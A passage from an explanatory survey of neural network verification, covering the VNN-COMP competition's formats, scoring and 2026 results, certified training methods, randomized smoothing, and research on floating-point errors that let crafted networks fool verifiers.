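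Since 2021 the organisers have required two file formats. ONNX is a general format for storing a network's layers and weights, so that a program can load a network trained with different software. VNN-LIB is a format for specifications, and each file describes what would count as a violation of the desired behaviour. A file for the earlier two-input example would list the conditions that both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the output is greater than 3. If the verifier shows that no values satisfy all these conditions, it has proven that the output is at most 3 for all inputs in that range.

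Some proposers had to change their networks because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express the properties they wanted to check. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The proposers wanted to check that its output stays close to a linear formula in the inputs, but the format could not relate outputs to inputs. They added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a layer that calculates the formula. In another benchmark, a network predicts settings for a power grid. Checking those settings requires sines and cosines, which the format lacked, so the proposers built the check into the network.

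VNN-LIB 2.0 allows arithmetic on inputs and outputs as well as non-linear operations. According to Ladner and colleagues, it comes with parsers for several programming languages, so teams no longer have to write their own. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in this version. For the others, tools could use version 1.0 if they did not support a feature of 2.0. The organisers aim to drop version 1.0 next year.

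### Scoring

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones. Earlier competitions also gave a bonus for speed, but the organisers dropped it in 2025. The organisers then convert the points on each benchmark into a score:

score = 100 × the tool's points / the best tool's points

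A tool with a negative total scores 0. The final result is the sum of these scores, so the maximum for the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 was 2,400.

This formula gives every benchmark equal weight regardless of size. The smallest benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, has 12 instances, and the largest, on classifying sentences, has 1,080. If the best tool solves every instance, each one is worth 8.3 points in the smallest benchmark and about 0.09 points in the largest. A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. For example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a traffic-sign benchmark after solving 36 of its 45 instances.

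The organisers do not know the correct answer for most instances. A tool's claim of proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the results may count some claims that are not proofs. SobolBox bases its claims of proof on sampling, which makes them unsound, but it received credit for 204 of them and scored 100 on two benchmarks.

Teams vote on which benchmarks to include. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams enter the regular track, and others with at least one vote enter the extended track. The two tracks have separate rankings.

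### Teams, networks and winners since 2020

The first competition, in 2020, had no ranking, and teams ran their tools on their own computers. According to the annual reports, 12 teams took part in 2021, 11 in 2022, 7 in 2023, and 8 in both 2024 and 2025, although one of the 2025 teams withdrew during the evaluation. In 2026 the ranking included 13 tools, while Ladner and colleagues mention 11 teams. The two numbers agree if each research group counts as one team, because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University entered two tools each. All seven tools ranked in 2025 returned in 2026, along with six new ones.

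α,β-CROWN has won every ranked competition, six in a row. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third in 2025, and in 2026 Vibecheck moved ahead of both.

The number of scored benchmarks fell from 12 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 30 in 2026. VGG-16 entered in 2022 and was still the largest network in 2026. Vision transformers followed in 2023, which widened the range of designs.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the regular track changes. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks for 2025. Seven of the extended benchmarks, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers, moved to the regular track in 2026, so a tool that had not improved could have received a very different total.

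### The results of 2026

The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table gives each tool's total score and the number of instances it solved.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
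| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

These counts cover only the regular track, since they match the summed results for its 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN therefore solved 94% of that track's instances. Dividing by the 3,618 instances in both tracks would wrongly give 87%. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in the extended track, where only six tools received a score.

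The ranking depends partly on the scoring rules. Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but finished behind both, largely because it entered only 11 benchmarks. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the sentence-classification instances but scored 0 there because of the penalty for wrong answers. Without that penalty, it would have had about 1,815 points in total, one more than PyRAT. A large penalty makes sense for tools that are supposed to give guarantees, but it makes third place depend on reliability as well as the number of problems solved.

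### A verifier written in two months

Vibecheck's score was less than 3% below the winner's. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. By comparison, α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018, and nine people worked on its 2026 entry.

More than half of the gap between the two tools came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Vibecheck matched or beat the winner's score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

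This is good evidence that building a strong verifier has become much easier for people who already know how verifiers work. Bak is an unusually well-qualified user of an AI assistant. He had already developed nnenum, he co-chairs the competition, and he proposed or co-proposed three of the regular benchmarks. Most of the methods Vibecheck combines were in published papers, and the code of the leading verifier was public. All 25 of the previous year's benchmarks returned in 2026, some in revised form, so the developers also had plenty of realistic problems to test their program on.

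The result does not show that a beginner could do the same, or that an AI system invented a better verification method. Wehbe and Bak describe only one component, the GPU program that splits problems into cases, as "maybe new". The two-month figure also leaves out the hours they worked and the price of using the model.

The same two researchers also worked on nnenum's 2026 entry, which came 11th. It ran without a GPU and lost many points for wrong answers, so the difference in rank is weak evidence about AI-written code itself. The result does show that a research group can now overtake its own established tool with a new program in a single season.

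### How many instances are easy?

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, entered SuperSimple to find out how many instances a basic tool can solve. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If that fails, it tries to prove the specification with CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if their bounds are too loose. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

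SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track. Of these, 823 came from the sentence-classification benchmark, which contains almost a third of the track's instances. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of instances.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So a standard attack is enough to refute most of the false specifications in the competition, and the more advanced methods mainly add proofs.

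Results also depend on how proposers chose their instances. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks of small photographs, but the α,β-CROWN team had made these benchmarks harder by removing every image that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple's lack of proofs therefore does not show that such proofs are always difficult, and its total does not estimate how much of an ordinary test set a simple tool could handle.

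Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good tools from simple ones. The clearest case is malware classification, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so those 13 can't measure further progress unless the organisers shorten the time limits.

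One of these is ACAS Xu, on which Reluplex needed about ten days of computing to get 166 answers in 2017. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances. α,β-CROWN usually took less than three seconds per instance, excluding startup time. The improvement is very large, even allowing for α,β-CROWN's modern GPU.

### What network size hides

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table compares the first- and third-placed tools on networks of very different sizes.

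| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
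| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The 18 proofs for VGG-16 are impressive because the verifier must pass its bounds through every layer of a very large network. But where only one pixel varies, a small change leaves most ReLUs clearly active or inactive, so the verifier has few cases to split. The benchmark's description also does not give the size of the changes. Readers can therefore infer little about the network's robustness from the statement that α,β-CROWN "verified a network with 138 million parameters".

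The lattice networks are structured so that many weights are zero. They also have only two inputs, so a tool can cover the whole input region by splitting it into small pieces. Even SobolBox, which only samples, scored 100 on this benchmark.

Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 specifications for VGG-16. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any for the drone controller, which has about half a million times fewer parameters. PyRAT and NNV found a few counterexamples for the controller but no proofs. The controller's specifications cover large ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states, so a verifier must split those regions many times.

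Vision transformers are difficult for another reason. They multiply input-dependent values together and use functions that are not piecewise linear, so linear bounds quickly become loose. At a perturbation radius of just 1/255, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances undecided, even though these transformers have fewer parameters than many of the ReLU networks it handled completely.

### The unsolved instances

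α,β-CROWN left 209 regular instances without a correct answer. Almost all concern images.

| Benchmark | Instances | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 28 | 30 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 23 | 100 seconds |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 22 | 6 minutes |
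| Traffic signs | 45 | 9 | 8 minutes |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 6 | 5 minutes |
| Four other benchmarks | 250 | 4 | varies |

Other tools solved some of these. Vibecheck took about four seconds to find a counterexample for one of the certified-training instances that every other tool failed on. ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer instances, which would settle the largest group in the table.

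ACT's result on transformers needs checking before anyone relies on it. The tool did far worse on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it solved 49 of 200 instances, and its developers' description of their methods does not mention transformers. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof for every remaining image might never be caught. ACT may not have made this error, but its score does not rule it out.

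More time would solve some of the remaining instances but not all. To build the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to settle 2,994 of them (5%), including 14% of those from one classifier. He deliberately included 18 of these unsettled problems among the benchmark's 60 instances.

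Attacks work well on the traffic-sign networks but proofs do not, which is the reverse of most other networks. Their weights or activations can only be −1 or 1, so their outputs change in jumps. No tool proved any specification, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples. For the remaining nine specifications, nobody knows whether the network is robust or the attacks were too weak.

### Do competitors choose problems that suit their own tools?

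Thirteen of the 24 regular benchmarks came from people who also entered a tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of these, including one with researchers at Northeastern University. This creates a risk that the winner placed first because the problems were chosen to suit it.

The results do not support that suspicion. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the 17 regular benchmarks that its team did not propose, and fell short of 100 only on three of the seven that its team proposed. Without those seven, the top four would stay in the same order, with α,β-CROWN at 1,700 points, Vibecheck at about 1,633, PyRAT at 1,433 and NeuralSAT at 1,373.

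α,β-CROWN's influence on the selection of instances is harder to remove. Kaulen sorted the certified-training problems by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them, so "difficult" in that benchmark means difficult for α,β-CROWN. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks use only images on which CROWN-like methods fail on their own. This filtering helps the benchmarks separate strong tools, but it also means the share of solved instances does not predict how often verification will succeed on a new network.

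Another benchmark came from a team at George Mason University, where NeuralSAT was developed. The team took problems from earlier years and rewrote the networks to make more ReLUs unstable without changing what the networks compute. The benchmark included both original and rewritten instances, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120.

Six of the nine organisers who wrote the 2026 report also worked on tools that competed, though none belonged to the winning team. Such overlap is common in small fields, where few outsiders could run such an event. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so other researchers can check the totals.

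### Expert tuning and a test without it

Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that teams must do so before the organisers publish the final instances, which prevents them from adjusting a tool to individual problems. But most benchmarks return every year, so teams have had years to learn what works on them. NNV's developers, for example, vary its sequence of methods depending on the benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The organisers list reducing the amount of tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

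The competition therefore measures how well a verifier performs when its own developers run it on a familiar type of problem. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) evaluated verifiers from a user's perspective, comparing several CPU and GPU tools on local robustness across 79 networks. No verifier was best on every instance, and different tools solved different problems, so a well-chosen combination could solve more than a single tool. Most of the tools supported only ReLU networks.

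This study was separate from the competition, although two of its authors, König and Holger Hoos, later published research with Kaulen. A tool can have the highest total score without being the best choice for every problem, so the study's result need not conflict with α,β-CROWN's six consecutive wins. On many of the easier ACAS Xu proofs in 2026, nnenum finished in under 0.3 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took about 1.4. That difference no longer affects competition scores, but it matters to someone with thousands of similar properties to check.

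α,β-CROWN has probably become more dominant since König and colleagues' comparison. In 2026, another tool solved more instances on only two regular benchmarks. These were the vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT's result is unexplained, and Tiny ImageNet, where Vibecheck solved one more. A new comparison on unfamiliar networks, with default settings, would show how much of this lead remains without expert tuning. Until then, an engineer with a new network has good reason to start with α,β-CROWN and, if it times out, to try at least one verifier that works differently.

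## Experiments on networks trained to be verifiable

In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, training for provable robustness made small digit classifiers much easier to verify but less accurate. Later researchers have tried to get the same benefit on harder images while losing less accuracy.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

An ordinary image classifier has counterexamples close to most images, so the claim that it is robust around a given image is usually false. Adversarial training removes many of these counterexamples by attacking each training image with projected gradient descent and training the network on the altered copy. The resulting network withstands many attacks, but its robustness is still hard to prove with a verifier.

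Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for a perturbation radius of 2/255. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, failed to fool it on 72.41% of test images. The researchers then tried to verify the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and proved none of them robust. Four other adversarially trained networks gave the same result. Melis et al. estimate the certified accuracy of all five networks at about 0%. This estimate is rough, because a network with a true certified accuracy of 20% would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about one time in ten.

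The main obstacle is loose bounds. In the earlier two-input example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 2, but intervals give a limit of 4. The network 2·ReLU(x1) has the same true range, and intervals bound it exactly. Unlike ordinary training, certified training favours the second kind of network, because it includes a verifier's bounds in the quantity it minimises. The benefit may not carry over to other verifiers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that networks trained against one relaxation can have lower certified accuracy under another.

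### The robust loss and its upper limit

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. Let z_i be the correct label's lead over label i. The usual loss for classifiers is:

L = log(1 + the sum of e^(−z_i) over all wrong labels)

Training for robustness aims to reduce the robust loss, which is the largest value of L for any image in the permitted region. Calculating it exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst image an attack finds, which may be lower than the robust loss. Wong and Kolter instead used an upper bound on the robust loss. They used linear relaxations to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on each lead, then substituted those bounds for the z_i in the formula. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023)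 calls the result the verified loss.

Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one leads by 2 on the original image, which gives a loss of 0.13. An attack finds an image where the lead is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The bounds guarantee only that the lead never falls below −1, so the verified loss is 1.31. The robust loss lies somewhere between 0.47 and 1.31. Training can reduce the verified loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds.

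### Training with intervals

In 2018 Gowal and colleagues calculated the verified loss with intervals, a method called IBP (interval bound propagation). For a layer with weights W and constants b, the centre and half-width of each interval follow from those of the layer before:

new centre = W × centre + b
new half-width = |W| × half-width

Here |W| is W with its negative entries made positive. The calculation takes roughly twice the work of running the network, so it is fast enough to repeat for every training image. Starting at the full radius makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues raised the radius gradually from 0 over hundreds of passes through the data, while placing less weight on the ordinary loss and more on the verified one.

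Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training with them produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds. CROWN's lower line, for example, switches from slope 0 to slope 1 when u exceeds |l|, so a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump. Interval bounds change continuously, which suits training that adjusts the weights in small steps.

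### MTL-IBP

Pure interval training produces networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate, probably because it penalises useful functions whose interval bounds happen to be loose. De Palma, Bunel and their co-authors therefore mixed the two losses in a method called MTL-IBP (the first three letters stand for multi-task learning):

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the attacked image + α × verified loss from intervals

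This α is a fixed setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The method is adversarial training at α = 0 and interval training at α = 1. In the two-label example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.89. A mixed loss can be lower than the true robust loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier provides the guarantee by checking the trained network.

SABR, a slightly older method, instead combines the two ideas by calculating intervals only for a small box around the attacked image. De Palma and colleagues found that, for both methods, settings whose loss came closer to the true robust loss did not necessarily give better networks.

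### The six benchmark models of 2026

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers behind the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. All six are convolutional networks (CNNs), a common design for images. He built the benchmark from 60,000 checks, 10,000 for each network, and Ladner and colleagues report the networks' results on these checks.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
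|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the CNN-7 mislabels about 43 of every 100 unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary networks mislabel fewer than five. In exchange for the extra errors, users would get a guarantee on 35 of the 100, against changes so small that their practical importance is disputed. TinyImageNet has 200 labels, so 41% is far better than guessing, though still too low for most uses.

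The 2,994 timeouts, at 1,000 seconds each, used about 830 hours of computing without producing a result. They also make networks harder to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but the share of images on which it is both correct and robust could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

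### Better results on the same images

A fair comparison needs the same images and the same radius. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Every row except SortNet's is for a seven-layer ReLU network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, benchmark models | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |
| MTL-IBP, automatic tuning | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
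| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

CC-Dist, by De Palma, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, are 2026 methods that start from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. AD-CERT trains a second network, the student, so that its label probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the originals, and adds the interval loss. CC-Dist matches the values in the last hidden layer instead. Melis and colleagues compared the two methods at a perturbation size of 2/255, using AD-CERT's settings for both. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. De Palma's published figure for CC-Dist is 64.60%.

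The automatically tuned results come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method and problem, and found that earlier researchers had often chosen poor settings. On TinyImageNet, better settings raised SABR's standard accuracy from the published 28.85% to 40.61%, and its certified accuracy from 20.46% to 28.86%. Many reported advances may therefore be due as much to tuning as to the new method.

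Small differences in the table mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues found that results varied by up to half a percentage point with the random starting point of training. They also followed the field's common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which inflates the scores. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were almost always worse.

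On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has barely improved since interval training began. With good settings, the plain 2018 method reaches 35.35%, almost the same as the newest methods. SortNet, an older design, reaches 40.39% by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that a score can change per unit of change in the input. In SortNet, changing every pixel by ε moves each score by at most ε, so if the top score leads by m, the label cannot change for any ε below m/2. A single run of the network proves this. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem. However, SortNet does much worse than the other methods at the two smaller radii.

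### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a different method, which does not analyse the network's layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The guarantee covers this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than the original network.

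Moving an image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. *Position* (2025), a paper that questions how much security such guarantees provide, gives the radius within which the winner stays the same:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

Here p1 is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote and p2 an upper limit on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.25, p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.1, then R is 0.32.

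Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a large network, so *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee therefore holds only "with high probability". At an error rate of 0.1%, an unlucky sample produces an invalid radius for at most one image in 1,000 on average. If the estimated limits on the shares are correct, the radius is valid and no image within it changes the winner of the exact vote.

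Smoothing works with any network that is practical to run many times, including networks far too large for branch and bound. But large radii require many runs. At an error rate of 0.1%, if all noisy copies receive the same label, the largest radius that can be proved is 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Predicting a label without a certificate also takes repeated runs, while a network from certified training needs only one.

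Smoothing also needs special training, because the network must cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which training on noisy images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 12.8% to 60.4%. This comparison used a different kind of noise and measured the sum of all pixel changes. The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, which reportedly makes certification almost ten times faster. The method's certified accuracy falls only from 86.1% to 81.0% as the radius grows from 0.5 to 3, while the best earlier method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. Such a large improvement needs independent checking, particularly of whether the guarantee accounts for the error in the simplified network.

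Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's radius is not comparable with 8/255 either, because it limits the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change in each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying a radius that large requires noise with a σ of about 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white.

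Large models can also have guarantees that do not depend on sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a fixed Lipschitz limit and one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a radius of 1, the networks' certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier networks of this kind. This radius cannot be a per-pixel limit, because changing every pixel by up to 1 would allow any image.

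### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

According to a theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), robust classifiers must lose some accuracy on certain kinds of data. Suppose an object belongs to class +1 or −1 and has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average, so a robust classifier has to ignore these features. If the only other feature is right 90% of the time, a robust classifier cannot be more than 90% accurate.

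The theorem proves that such data can exist, but it doesn't show that photographs are like this. People barely notice changes of 8/255, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on photographs. Nobody knows whether a network that verifiers can handle could match people's accuracy and robustness.

The teachers and students in the AD-CERT experiments have the same design, so comparing them helps to separate the drop in performance due to robustness from the drop due to provability.

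| Images and radius | Standard accuracy, teacher | Standard accuracy, student | Accuracy under attack, teacher | Accuracy under attack, student | Certified accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

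At 8/255, making the network provable lowered its standard accuracy by almost 20 points, beyond any loss from adversarial training. The teacher withstood attacks on more images than the student did, so robustness alone does not explain the drop. On TinyImageNet, the drop was less than 7 points, and the low accuracy came mostly from the design of the network or the difficulty of the images.

Most of the accuracy lost by making networks verifiable therefore seems to be the fault of current methods. The gains from better tuning and SortNet's lead at 8/255 both support this view. The long standstill at that radius could suggest a fixed limit only for ReLU networks trained with intervals, since SortNet exceeds it. The theorems on intervals may explain part of the standstill, but they do not predict a figure near 35%.

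Better verifiers would help most at 2/255, where timeouts leave many images undecided. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student withstands the attacks on 36.69% of the images, and its certified accuracy is 35.84%. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.85 percentage points, so any large improvement has to come from the training method or the network design.

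## Tests of the verifiers themselves

Researchers count an image towards certified accuracy when a verifier reports a proof for it, so the figure is only as reliable as the verifier. A reported proof can be wrong because the verifier's code contains a mistake, or because the computer running the network produces different numbers from the ones the verifier analyzed.

### Exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic

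Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and a scale factor. The double-precision format keeps about 16 decimal digits. Near 10^16 it can represent only every second whole number, so a computer that adds 1 to 10^16 has to round the result, and it rounds back to 10^16. The order of a sum therefore matters:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

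Numerical precision can also change the computed result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is exactly 1, gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which many networks use.

A neuron in a large network may add thousands of numbers, and there are about 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. The order depends on the hardware and software, and it can change from one run to the next when many processors share the work. As a result, the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image.

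Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it actually runs. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. For example, a verifier that uses intervals, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 as [1, 1], which is correct in exact arithmetic. But a program that computes the sum as (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 returns 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both answers.

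Interval arithmetic can bound a deployed network's output, but only if the verifier accounts for the orders of addition that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues argue that this requirement makes practical soundness computationally much harder to achieve. Increasing the verifier's numerical precision does not help, because this brings the verifier closer to the exact network while the deployed network still rounds.

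### Attacks on verifiers

Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex's precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Other researchers later saw both Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks, according to Jia and Rinard (2020) in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Jia and Rinard set out to produce such errors deliberately.

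Jia and Rinard trained one classifier for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran each with five versions of the same calculation available in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. MIPVerify had found each network robust around 32 images from its dataset. For each image and each version, they searched the supposedly safe region around the image for another image that the network labelled differently when run.

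| How the computer ran the network | False proofs exposed, digits (of 32) | False proofs exposed, photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, or 26%. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. An engineer who switches to a faster method after verification can therefore invalidate a proof even if the network's weights stay the same.

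Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image so that MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. On an ordinary image, the correct label's score usually exceeds the others by far more than the rounding error, so the result does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the adjusted ones. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the image, they made CROWN prove a false specification and found counterexamples on all five versions.

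In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues instead exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, according to Szász and colleagues. Verifiers based on bound propagation do not compute their bounds with such a solver, so they do not have this weakness.

Szász and colleagues attacked verifiers that account for their own rounding errors. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on a computer that adds numbers in a certain order or uses a certain precision. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks. Unlike the attack on MIPVerify, theirs can work even when the verifier and the deployed network use the same precision. It also needs no special input, and in the right environment the network can misclassify almost everything.

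How much this matters depends on who supplied the network. The attacker has to prepare the network and know a lot about the computer that will run it, so a company that trains its own network has little reason to fear such sabotage and can probably treat rounding as a small uncertainty near the limit of each specification. A company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network is much more vulnerable, because the stranger can design the network to pass.

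### Test problems with known answers

Ordinary coding mistakes are easier to look for, provided the tester already knows the right answers. Manino's SAT ReLU set supplies those answers because he classified its 100 logical formulas beforehand. Half of the formulas can be made true, so their specifications have counterexamples, and half cannot. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

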